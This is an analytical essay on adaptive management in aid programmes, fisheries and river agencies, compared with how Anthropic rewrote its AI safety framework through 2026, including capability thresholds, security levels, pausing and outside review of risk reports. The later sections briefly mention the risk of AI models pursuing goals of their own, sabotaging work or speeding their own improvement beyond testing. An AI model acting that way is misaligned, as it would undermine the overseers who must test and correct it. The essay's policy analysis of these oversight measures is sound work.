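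Export figures can't settle the matter either. Echelon's *Sri Lanka Failed To Diversify Exports and Fell Behind the Region* (2026) reports a think-tank director's complaint that the country's range of exports is still too narrow, but the main comparison it quotes covers 2000 to 2015, before the team first met. Since then, Sri Lanka has gone through a pandemic and defaulted on its foreign debt.

### Reviewing a reform already under way in Mozambique

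In Mozambique, the Harvard group worked on a public finance reform that had already begun. *Opening Adaptation Windows onto Public Financial Management Reform Gaps in Mozambique* (Andrews, McNaught and Samji, 2018) describes an "adaptation window", a moment when reformers stop, acknowledge what is going wrong, change the reform and gather support for the change. The window makes admitting a problem part of the plan, and it resembles the review clause in a law or safety framework.

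Mozambique also shows how much a review of this kind may miss. *Saga and limits of public financial management* (2021) reports that the government had gradually moved towards more transparent financial systems with the help of large amounts of aid. But in 2016, according to DAI's *Q&A with Public Finance Expert Nádia Hassamo*, it emerged that state-owned companies had taken $2 billion in government-guaranteed loans that were missing from the national accounts, and donors froze their aid.

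*Saga and limits of public financial management* attributes the spread of corruption to elite capture, a weak opposition and a lack of separation between powers, so the scandal isn't proof of isomorphic mimicry. Officials reviewing their own reforms can fix a slow payment system, but they probably can't do much about these political problems.

### Tanneries in Bangladesh and conflict in Nepal

Donors have also built adaptation into their own programmes. A review by Dasandi, Laws and colleagues (2019), *What Does the Evidence Tell Us about 'Thinking and Working Politically'*, describes a programme in Bangladesh to move leather tanneries from a dangerously polluted site to a modern industrial park. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) and the Asia Foundation, a non-governmental organisation, supported the programme. Staff held regular "strategy testing" sessions to consider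 whether recent events should change their approach. They then updated the programme's documents, which gave the donor a record of each decision. Between sessions, they made smaller adjustments as problems arose.

By 2015, 148 of the 155 tanneries with plots at the new park had begun substantial construction. This is encouraging, but construction is only a step towards less pollution. We also can't tell from this figure how many tanneries would have started building without the programme.

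A British-funded programme in Nepal ran for 13 years on a budget of £33 million. Research into the causes of the country's conflict led its staff to shift their focus from general good governance to those causes. Unlike the groups in the Punjab and Nigerian trials, they had to reconsider their goals. Independent evaluations credited the programme with helping to make Nepal's politics more inclusive, though such a broad change has many possible causes.

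### What the case studies leave out

Dasandi and colleagues reviewed 44 case studies of politically informed aid, a category that overlaps with problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) and adaptive management. They found the case studies by asking experts and searching online. Insiders had written most of the case studies. Only one considered what would have happened without the programme, and to the reviewers' knowledge only one had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Few discussed failures or explained what they counted as success.

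The explanations for success were also suspiciously similar. Politically astute leaders, local control, flexible money and long-term commitment from donors came up repeatedly, whether the programme dealt with justice or infrastructure. If every place needs its own solution, the lessons should vary more. An influential 2014 study of seven successful programmes had listed the same factors, and later authors may have found them because they were looking for them.

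Studying only successful programmes can make an irrelevant feature look essential. Suppose 80 percent of all programmes have flexible funding and it makes no difference to results. About 80 percent of the successes will then have flexible funding, so it will seem important. A reader could discover the mistake only by looking at the failures, about 80 percent of which will also have it.

The sample also includes few programmes focused on the places where the approach ought to be most useful. Only seven of the 44 worked exclusively in countries on the World Bank's list of fragile situations, where Honig's statistics suggest that freedom from headquarters matters most.

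Two of the reviewers, Heather Marquette and Mark Robinson, were insiders who had helped found an international network for people interested in politically informed aid, and British and Australian aid money partly funded the review. Duncan Green, another prominent figure in the field, called the findings "pretty damning" in *What does the evidence tell us about 'thinking and working politically'* (Green, 2019). Dasandi and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that adaptive aid works better, not that it fails.

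People also use the term "adaptive management" loosely, which adds to the difficulty. MFAT's *Adaptive Management Project Phase 1 Report*, a review for New Zealand's foreign ministry, found that large donors appeared to have accepted the idea without making their approaches systematic. An average result for "adaptive programmes" would mean little if some of them change their strategy every quarter and others only hold an annual meeting.

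### Adaptive work inside ordinary contracts

In a more recent study, *Adaptive Baseline and Strategy*, Lonsdale, Green and Pruden (2025) set out to avoid some of these weaknesses by following three large programmes from the beginning. DFAT had commissioned all three to be adaptive, and the contractor DT Global runs them.

*What have we learned from setting up large-scale adaptive management programmes?* (Lonsdale, Pruden and Green, 2025) discloses that DT Global also funded the study. According to DT Global's *Tracking Adaptive Management Initiative* (2024), Lonsdale leads the company's work on adaptive management and is technical director of the Papua New Guinea programme, Pruden is the company's knowledge lead, and Green advises that programme as a "critical friend". The study therefore has the same insider problem as the earlier case studies, although it at least records the starting conditions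 before anyone knows the results.

| Programme | Budget | Position at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea, support for civil society | A$80 million over four years | Partners already had claims on most of the money |
| Timor-Leste, economic governance | A$67 million until 2030 | Projects inherited from an earlier programme had overcommitted the budget |
| Samoa, economic governance | A$45 million over eight years | The budget was highly flexible, but a new government was hesitant to engage |

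The problem in Papua New Guinea began before DT Global signed the contract. DFAT had cut the budget and promised money to existing partners, and four of the five components already had designs. Only one of the 12 partner organisations the programme inherited had much ambition to work adaptively. The programme's managers eventually planned to run about a fifth of the portfolio in a highly adaptive way. They also won agreement for a fund of A$400,000 a year, or 2 percent of the budget, to respond to new opportunities.

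In Timor-Leste and Samoa, the managers asked to change the programmes' final goals, but DFAT let them change only the intermediate ones. That may have been sensible, since a contractor that can rewrite its final goals can make almost any result look like success. Barder and Ramalingam prefer a similar arrangement, with a fixed outcome and flexible activities, but the Timor-Leste programme initially had little uncommitted money for new activities.

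In Samoa, by contrast, the programme began with no work plan, no monitoring strategy and no account of how its activities would lead to its goals. Its managers feared that they would feel uncomfortable without a plan and agree to any government request, even one that might do little good.

Lonsdale and colleagues also tried to measure how adaptive each programme needed to be. Managers scored their programme from 0 to 2 on 15 questions about matters such as political sensitivity and conflict, and an adviser moderated the scores. A total above 20 out of 30 meant that a programme needed a highly adaptive approach. Papua New Guinea scored 24 and Samoa 23. Timor-Leste's reported total was 20, just short of the threshold, although its three subtotals add up to 21, which would pass it. Political turmoil soon after the assessment increased Timor-Leste's need for adaptation, which suggests that a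 one-off decision about how flexible a plan should be can go out of date.

Adaptation also turned out to be expensive. It requires more frequent data, more management time and more administration, because staff run many small experiments instead of a few large activities. Lonsdale and colleagues believe that better results will justify the expense, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their first paper covers only the setting-up stage. Several of its recommendations, including larger unallocated budgets and less micromanagement by DFAT, would also suit DT Global, the company that paid for the paper. But the paper also criticises DT Global, for instance for not giving the Samoan team enough early help with monitoring.

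The finding about money is believable even though its source has a stake in it, because anyone can compare the commitments in a contract with what the budget allows. An AI developer could make the same mistake by promising to revise its safeguards whenever tests reveal a new danger while assigning all its safety staff to the next product launch.

### Telling adaptation from drift

Lonsdale and colleagues complain that many programmes call themselves adaptive but cannot substantiate it, a problem they call "adaptive washing". To guard against this, they recommend that managers agree criteria for choosing activities and keep a log of what they decide to drop, adapt, keep or improve. They also want each programme to have an early strategy, because too much unallocated money without one can lead to "flexible chaos".

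Defenders of adaptive aid generally accept that it needs discipline of this kind. Barder and Ramalingam compare it to evolution, which requires variation, a standard that separates good changes from bad ones, and a process that spreads the good changes and ends the rest. By that comparison, a programme that tries many things but never stops any of them is not adapting. They think aid agencies have been too tolerant of failure. Mark Moran, a reader of their article, objected that intermediate or unexpected results often turn out to be more important than the planned ones, so a funder may get a little of what it paid for and a lot of something else. A standard fixed at the beginning would count that as failure even if the substitute was more valuable.

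Another defence is that evaluators may give up too early. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Overcoming Premature Evaluation* (2016) argues that a programme's results may dip before they improve, and that political change often comes suddenly after years without visible progress. Gun control campaigners, for example, might achieve nothing until a mass shooting changes public opinion, and a funder who judged them the year before would have closed them down. The article suggests looking for earlier signs of progress, such as new relationships between organisations and evidence that staff are learning.

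This is a fair point about campaigns, but it could also justify continuing a programme that will never succeed, since a programme can build good relationships and learn a lot without having any effect. Managers can reduce that risk by recording in advance which early signs they expect and by when, though they may still close a programme that would have succeeded a year later.

Fair comparisons are easier within a programme than between whole countries, where, as defenders also point out, differences and changing conditions make them difficult. In another comment on Barder and Ramalingam's article, Rick Davies described four maternal and infant health projects in Indonesia whose annual reviews he had led. He observed that each district had carried out its project somewhat differently, partly by accident, and that the results had varied too. Adaptive programmes produce many differences of this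 kind. If managers recorded them along with the results, they could compare districts that changed course with similar ones that did not.

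## Reviews of adaptive management in rivers, forests and fisheries

Rick Davies wanted to compare Indonesian districts that had ended up with different projects partly by accident. Walters and Holling had asked fishery managers to create such differences on purpose and compare the results. Environmental agencies have promised to work this way since the early 1980s, long enough for reviewers to count how often they did.

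### How often managers ran the experiment

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) reviewed 25 adaptive management planning exercises he had joined over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest either ended with no visible product or continued with planners refining their computer models. In *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, Walters (2007) put the number of attempts at more than 100 and reported that most had never produced an experimental programme.

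Walters sets a demanding standard because he treats "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms. A manager who sensibly revised a quota as new fish counts came in would not qualify. His first count of projects also includes only those that had sought the kind of help he offered.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, began with every published article on ecology, fisheries, forestry or conservation that used the term "adaptive management", then narrowed the set in stages.

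| What remained at each stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles mentioning adaptive management | 1,336 |
| Articles giving it prominence in the title, abstract or keywords | 316 |
| Articles claiming to describe a real project | 61 |
| Separate projects in those articles | 54 |
| Projects with numerical results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared results with a model of how the system works | 13 |

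They checked the last 13 for six elements: goals agreed with the people affected, at least two options, a statistical method for interpreting the results, action, regular monitoring, and a change of practice in response. By their count, only four projects had all six: the management of American waterfowl, the reintroduction of a New Zealand bird called the hihi, the restoration of sand-mined land in Australia, and the monitoring of British schemes for wildlife-friendly farming. In their table, only five of the 13 lasted ten years or more.

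The review's headline figure is that fewer than 5 percent of the articles describe a project. This is not a success rate, because most of the other articles were not meant to describe one. The fairer fraction is 13 of the 54 claimed projects, or about a quarter. That is close to Walters's seven in 25, although the two counts measure different things.

Both counts miss some projects. Westgate and colleagues expect that government reports contain good examples, particularly in fisheries, where their search found none. Failures probably go unpublished even more often. A reply to Walters, *Managing Science/Management Partnerships* (1998), welcomed his paper because such problems were at last "emerging from unpublished practice". Another 58 articles described projects still being set up, nearly as many as the articles on projects under way or finished. Many of the 58 were recent, so some of their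 projects may have produced results later.

The reviews therefore give a reasonable idea of how rarely agencies carry out the full method, but they do not show whether a fixed plan would have done better. Showing that would require results from comparable rivers or forests under both kinds of plan, and neither review collected results from fixed plans. Westgate and colleagues maintain that no other approach is clearly superior, which may be true, but their data cannot test it. Agencies also tend to choose adaptive management for contested and poorly understood problems, where a fixed plan might have failed too.

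### Why so few got that far

In seven of Walters's cases, agencies followed the first computer model by paying for more data and more elaborate models, which looked like progress and avoided controversy. But a better model often can't settle the question, because the historical records don't contain the answer. In the Great Lakes, for example, lake trout collapsed after fishing and an invasion of parasitic sea lampreys increased at about the same time. A model that attributes the collapse to lampreys can fit the records as well as one that attributes it to fishing, yet the two have different implications for whether to spend money killing lampreys. To separate the effects, somebody has to change one of these factors and leave the other alone.

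Walters still thought modelling was worth doing first. On the Kootenai River, a model helped explain why endangered sturgeon had stopped breeding successfully after engineers built a dam. Breeding should have failed years earlier than it did if the cause was lost backwater habitat, and years later if the cause was lost nutrients. Because of the model, managers avoided two expensive remedies that would probably not have helped the sturgeon.

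Experiments also need long-term monitoring at several sites, since fish populations may take a decade or two to respond fully. Present users bear the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the next generation of managers. Standard economic appraisal adds to this imbalance by discounting future benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit 20 years away counts for about 55 percent of its value.

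Walters thought opponents often compared these costs with the wrong alternative. Nuclear power stations on the Hudson River were drawing in and killing fish larvae, and people disagreed about whether this reduced the number of adult fish. Shutting the stations down for refuelling at the same time every second year would have let biologists compare years with high and low losses, at a cost of several million dollars a year. But environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that could cost as much as $1 billion, and even a 10 percent chance of having to build them meant an expected cost of $100 million.

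An agency can also pay for a large change and learn almost nothing from it. Dam operators on the Columbia River gave up electricity worth more than $40 million a year to release extra water each spring, hoping to carry young salmon past predators more quickly. Hatcheries, habitats and conditions at sea were changing too, so nobody could isolate the effect of the water. Walters would have varied the releases on a planned schedule, such as extra water every other year, which would have lost less power and given clearer evidence.

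Officials have reasons to avoid such experiments even when the case for them is good. Anyone who proposes one must admit to not knowing the answer and face immediate complaints. Any harm from waiting comes later, and the problem may go away by itself or pass to a successor. Walters concluded that delay is often rational for the decision maker, so better arguments for experiments may achieve little. Experiments had also struggled where several agencies had overlapping powers, as in the Florida Everglades, while most of those that went ahead had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people behind them. In his 2007 paper, Walters traced most failures to a lack of resources for monitoring, decision makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of leading.

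These explanations come from someone who had spent decades promoting the experiments and might therefore blame the institutions before the method. Westgate and colleagues give a similar list, but found no article reporting that the burden of monitoring had ended a project. The reasons are plausible, but they rest mostly on practitioners' experience.

### Artificial floods below Glen Canyon Dam

One of the 13 projects is on the Colorado River, where Glen Canyon Dam holds back most of the sand that used to rebuild beaches in the Grand Canyon downstream. Tributaries below the dam still bring in some sand. In its 1995 environmental impact statement, the government assumed that this sand would build up on the riverbed for several years, and that an occasional artificial flood would then lift it onto the banks.

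In spring 1996, the operators tested the idea by releasing 45,000 cubic feet of water a second for seven days. Scientists surveyed the sandbars before and after the flood and measured how much sand the water carried. The flood built up beaches within days, as its designers had hoped, but much of the sand came from the submerged parts of existing sandbars. The river soon washed many of the new deposits away. Later measurements showed that the river usually carries new tributary sand downstream within weeks or months, so the sand was not accumulating as the plan had assumed.

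The government then timed floods to follow large deliveries of sand from tributaries. It held floods in 2004 and 2008, and in 2012 it adopted a standing procedure that allows a flood in spring or autumn when measurements and modelling show that enough new sand has arrived. An outsider could have compared the 1995 assumption with the sand measurements and seen why the policy had to change, but 16 years passed between the first flood and the standing procedure.

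The river has only one such dam, so researchers have no untreated canyon for comparison. Instead, they build competing models and see which best predicts what happens after a release. This worked fairly well for sand, which responds quickly, but wildlife is harder to predict. Walters warned in 1997 that small floods might restore beaches for boaters without helping native fish. He also pointed out that songbirds, peregrine falcons and a popular trout fishery had thrived under the dam's steady flows. The 2008 flood greatly increased the number of young rainbow trout, which was a problem because trout compete with the endangered humpback chub and eat its young. The experiments could show how a flood affects each species, but people who favored different species still had to decide which mattered more.

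### Promises to adjust later

American agencies adopted the term "adaptive management" more readily than the method. Ruhl (2011) wrote that the "learning while doing" in their regulations and policies sounds like "contingency planning on steroids". One federal rule requires developers who destroy wetlands to include an adaptive management plan in their proposals for replacing the wetlands, but leaves local officials to work out the appropriate measures when a problem appears.

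Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, call the diluted version of adaptive management "a/m-lite". It almost always lacks a testable hypothesis, and at its worst it is a pretext for postponing hard decisions. They cite a plan for the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming, where local people strongly supported feeding the elk in winter. The agency wanted to reduce the herd from 13,000 to 11,000 and promised to move away from feeding under a "structured framework" of criteria, but it never described the framework or defined the criteria.

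Such plans are hard to reconcile with American law, under which agencies are expected to study the consequences of a decision, make it and then defend it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to examine the effects of a major action before they take it. The Endangered Species Act forbids them to do anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. An agency that plans to work out the details later may be unable to show a judge that it has met either requirement.

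Ruhl and Fischman found 120 federal court decisions that used the phrase "adaptive management" by May 2010. In 31 of them, the judges considered whether the agency's use of adaptive management was legal, and the government lost more than half of those. This loss rate is weaker evidence against adaptive management than it appears, because some of the losses had other causes and environmental agencies often lose anyway. In an earlier study they cite, the Forest Service won only 57.6 percent of 729 cases about its management decisions. The sample also includes only plans that someone challenged.

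The judges' reasons are more informative than the count of wins and losses. In one case, the Forest Service relaxed its limits on campfires in a California wilderness despite evidence that fires did damage, saying it would monitor the results and adjust. The court held that this plan did not address the evidence the agency already had.

Ruhl and Fischman learned most from two rulings by the same judge, Oliver Wanger, about the pumps and dams that move water through California's Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. Both rulings concerned protected fish and plans that relied on adaptive management. The plan for the delta smelt had an elaborate table of risk criteria. If conditions met the criteria, a working group had to convene and "consider" changes to the pumping. The plan's procedures were more detailed than most, but Wanger rejected it because the group could meet, consider changes and do nothing.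 He accepted the adaptive part of the salmon plan, which had definite criteria for reopening the decision and enforceable limits on operations in the meantime.

Courts have also stopped agencies from dropping the monitoring they learn from. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994, which covers 24.4 million acres, allowed logging on condition that agencies survey for certain rare species, in some cases before any trees were cut. Ten years later, the government tried to end the surveys. A court agreed that the government could change how it balanced timber and wildlife, but ruled that it first had to analyse and disclose the consequences of ending the surveys, because the original plan had justified them as a way to find out whether species would survive. An AI developer would not have to do the same before deleting a test from its safety framework unless a law or the framework itself required it.

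Judges generally don't require agencies to run experiments, and a district court upheld the elk plan despite its missing criteria. A legal duty to adapt may not help if nobody pays for the measurements. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters gives the example of California's marine reserves. The law required an adaptive approach to evaluating them, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves were working.

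Later legal reviews describe a similar pattern. Fischman and Ruhl, in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, found that courts had overturned some diluted plans and insisted on more rigorous analysis. A memorandum from the Environmental Defense Fund (2018) reports that courts have tended to uphold plans that are specific about monitoring and the thresholds for considering action.

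### Decision triggers

Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz proposed making such thresholds a regular part of adaptive plans. A decision trigger is a monitored value or event, agreed in advance, that obliges a manager to act or review the policy. Their 2011 report to the US Forest Service, *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, describes it as a type of "pre-negotiated commitment". The parties argue about the trigger before they know whom it will hurt, and afterwards anyone can check whether the agency acted as agreed. Capability thresholds in AI frameworks are meant to work the same way.

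The salmon plan that Wanger accepted contained a trigger of this kind. Salmon eggs begin to die if the river is too warm, so managers measure its temperature. If they cannot keep it at or below 56°F (about 13°C), they must reopen formal consultation with the federal fisheries agency about how they run the dams, with a view to changing the plan.

This trigger forces a review but not a particular outcome, so a determined agency could still reopen the consultation and change very little. A stricter trigger would also specify the response, such as a set release of cold water from a dam. That would be harder to evade, but it might be the wrong response in a drought, when using the cold water in June could leave none for September.

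A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. Fishery managers often judge the size of a stock by how much each boat catches for a given effort, because those figures are easy to collect. Walters warns that these figures tend to overestimate abundance. Boats go where the remaining fish are, so catches can hold up while the stock shrinks, and a trigger based on catches may go off only after the stock has collapsed.

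Even with the right measure, the agency may set the trigger at a value it never expects to reach. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-making triggers, adaptive management, and natural resources law and planning*, consider where to set a trigger the most difficult question. Much depends on the baseline. Suppose a river once had 50,000 salmon a year and now has 10,000. A trigger at half the present number allows the run to fall to 5,000 before anybody has to act, whereas a trigger at half the historical number would have required action long ago. Some groups therefore want more cautious triggers that account for past losses, while those who would have to give up water or timber have reason to resist.

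Counting errors complicate the choice further. Suppose the managers in this invented case want to act whenever the run falls to 5,000, and their counts have a standard error of 20 percent. If they wait for a count below 5,000, they will miss a fall to exactly that level half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, they must act on any count below about 6,650. But then a run of 8,000 will set off a false alarm about one year in five.

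If they could halve the error, they could lower the trigger to about 5,800, and a run of 8,000 would cause a false alarm only about once in 300 years. But halving a random counting error takes roughly four times as many observations. An agency that spends less on monitoring must accept either more false alarms, which will make the trigger unpopular, or a greater risk that the trigger will fail to go off when the fish are in trouble.

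## The published record: how AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

Capability thresholds are decision triggers too, but each developer sets the thresholds for its own models and can move them before a model reaches them. Comparing published versions of a framework gives good evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic has the longest published record, beginning in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

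The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all nine versions of the policy that the company had issued by July 2026. Version 3.4 was still the one on the company's policy page in mid-November, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 set stricter protections for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, intending to fill them in as it learned more. The table compares five clauses across the three main versions.

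| Clause | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors, otherwise at Anthropic's choice |
| Escape clause | An "extreme emergency" | A rival is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None, because the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations |
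| Safeguards set in advance | Detailed lists up to ASL-3 | Standards that describe outcomes | No lists for future models |
| Automated AI research | No threshold of its own | Two thresholds from March 2025 | One threshold, close to the higher of the earlier two |
| Security against states | Left to later levels | Implied at later levels, never defined in detail | A recommendation to the whole industry |

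### Loosening the details in 2024 and 2025

Before issuing version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Its update log lists four ways the company had not followed its rules to the letter.

| Rule in the 2023 policy | What Anthropic had done | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Lengthened the interval to six months |
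| Use certain placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used other tasks, which it considered better, without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to amend |
| Design tests to give warning well before a model becomes dangerous, with a sixfold margin | Relied on rough predictions in one subject | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |
| Draw out a model's full ability during testing | Left out some basic techniques | Began tracking such gaps |

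In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule as well as its own practice. It argued, sensibly, that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. But a three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling the time allowed between tests, and nobody reading the 2023 policy could have predicted that a late test would lead to a looser deadline. The change was therefore closer to Anthropic merely changing its mind than to adaptive management. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them themselves.

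Version 2.0 also replaced specified tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The rules for ASL-3 likewise now described the protection a model needed instead of the particular controls that would provide it. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models that reached the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups.

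A revision in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the changelog, Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that month. Karnofsky, who was then working on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available, but the changelog mentions neither point.

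### From a promise to pause to permission to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Read plainly, this means the company will not train or deploy such models until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits the quoted sentence. A table in the new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column, and what every developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low in another. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second column on its own.

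The earlier promise was never absolute. Williams and Freund trace how an exception in a footnote widened. In 2023 it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The 2024 wording let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. This extension from emergencies to ordinary competition came 16 months before the rewrite that drew the attention.

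Anthropic changed the text without ever having to show that this clause applied. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Conditions on an escape clause do little to restrain a developer that can amend the whole policy without meeting them.

The April 2026 revision, version 3.1, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November the company used that freedom, at least in part, by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier,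 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he wants to slow it down.

### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. The threshold addresses the concern that models able to do AI research could speed up their own improvement too much for anyone to test them in time. The 2023 policy had a related trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 Anthropic demoted that trigger to a "checkpoint" that called for further study, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

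Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept a threshold based on the higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

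With Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for more capable models, whether or not they crossed the capability threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Some of the analysis therefore continued, but Anthropic had dropped the requirement for it just as that requirement was about to become relevant.

Readers then asked what "two years of progress" meant, since it could refer to researchers' productivity or to the overall improvement of AI. Version 3.1 specified overall improvement, which is usually the harder standard to meet because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

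Under Version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. For example, if computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

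The July text also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice as fast as the highest pace ever sustained without it. Suppose models improved ninefold a year before automation, and that without AI tools the gain would now have slowed to threefold. If AI tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But the pace is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't qualify. This position is coherent, but an AI that does half the field's work seems to deserve its own trigger, and version 3.4 itself suggests that earlier, less demanding thresholds might be sensible.

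METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in the new definition by 15 July, a week after that definition took effect.

### Security against states

Anthropic's security against government hackers changed less in practice than on paper. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them, but it dropped the expectation that it would do much more once its models became more dangerous. Such security is usually measured on a scale from the think tank RAND. Security Level 4 would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers, and Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones. In Anthropic's framework, Level 4 now appears only among the recommendations to the industry.

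To show the scale of the difficulty, Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, quoted RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This is good evidence against a company promising Level 5 by itself, but weaker evidence about Level 4, the standard that Anthropic actually removed from its own commitments. Karnofsky's argument applies to both levels. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build defences against state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

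### What Anthropic added

The largest addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decision to proceed. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, covering the models it sells and, if they pose significantly greater risks, those it uses internally. If its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive.

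Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that an outsider couldn't properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. Reviewers see an almost complete text, must have no financial interest in the company, and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic calls this an experiment, since there are no established organisations for such work.

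The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments", but the company promises to grade its own progress and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. Some of the early goals resembled the activity row of a logframe. One was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had done so, and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Another goal was closer to an outcome. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it had paid to look for weaknesses, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Finishing early may reflect hard work or an easy target, since Anthropic both set the goal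 and judged whether it had been met.

Version 3 also makes promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival at that level has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
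| A rival has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises closely resemble the conditional promise "I will pause for as long as you do", and they are hard to apply for the same reason: it is hard to see what rivals are doing. Anthropic will continue by default and has no obligation to delay without clear evidence about its rivals. The second promise no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

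The revisions since February have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about them. In July the company committed to disclosing every redaction. The same revision cut the audience for the unredacted report from all staff with ordinary security clearance to at least 200 employees, on the grounds that some of the material had become too sensitive. Anthropic relies on these readers to object if the public version hides too much. Reports may also now describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which gives more time for thorough work but can leave them further out of date when new models arrive every few weeks.

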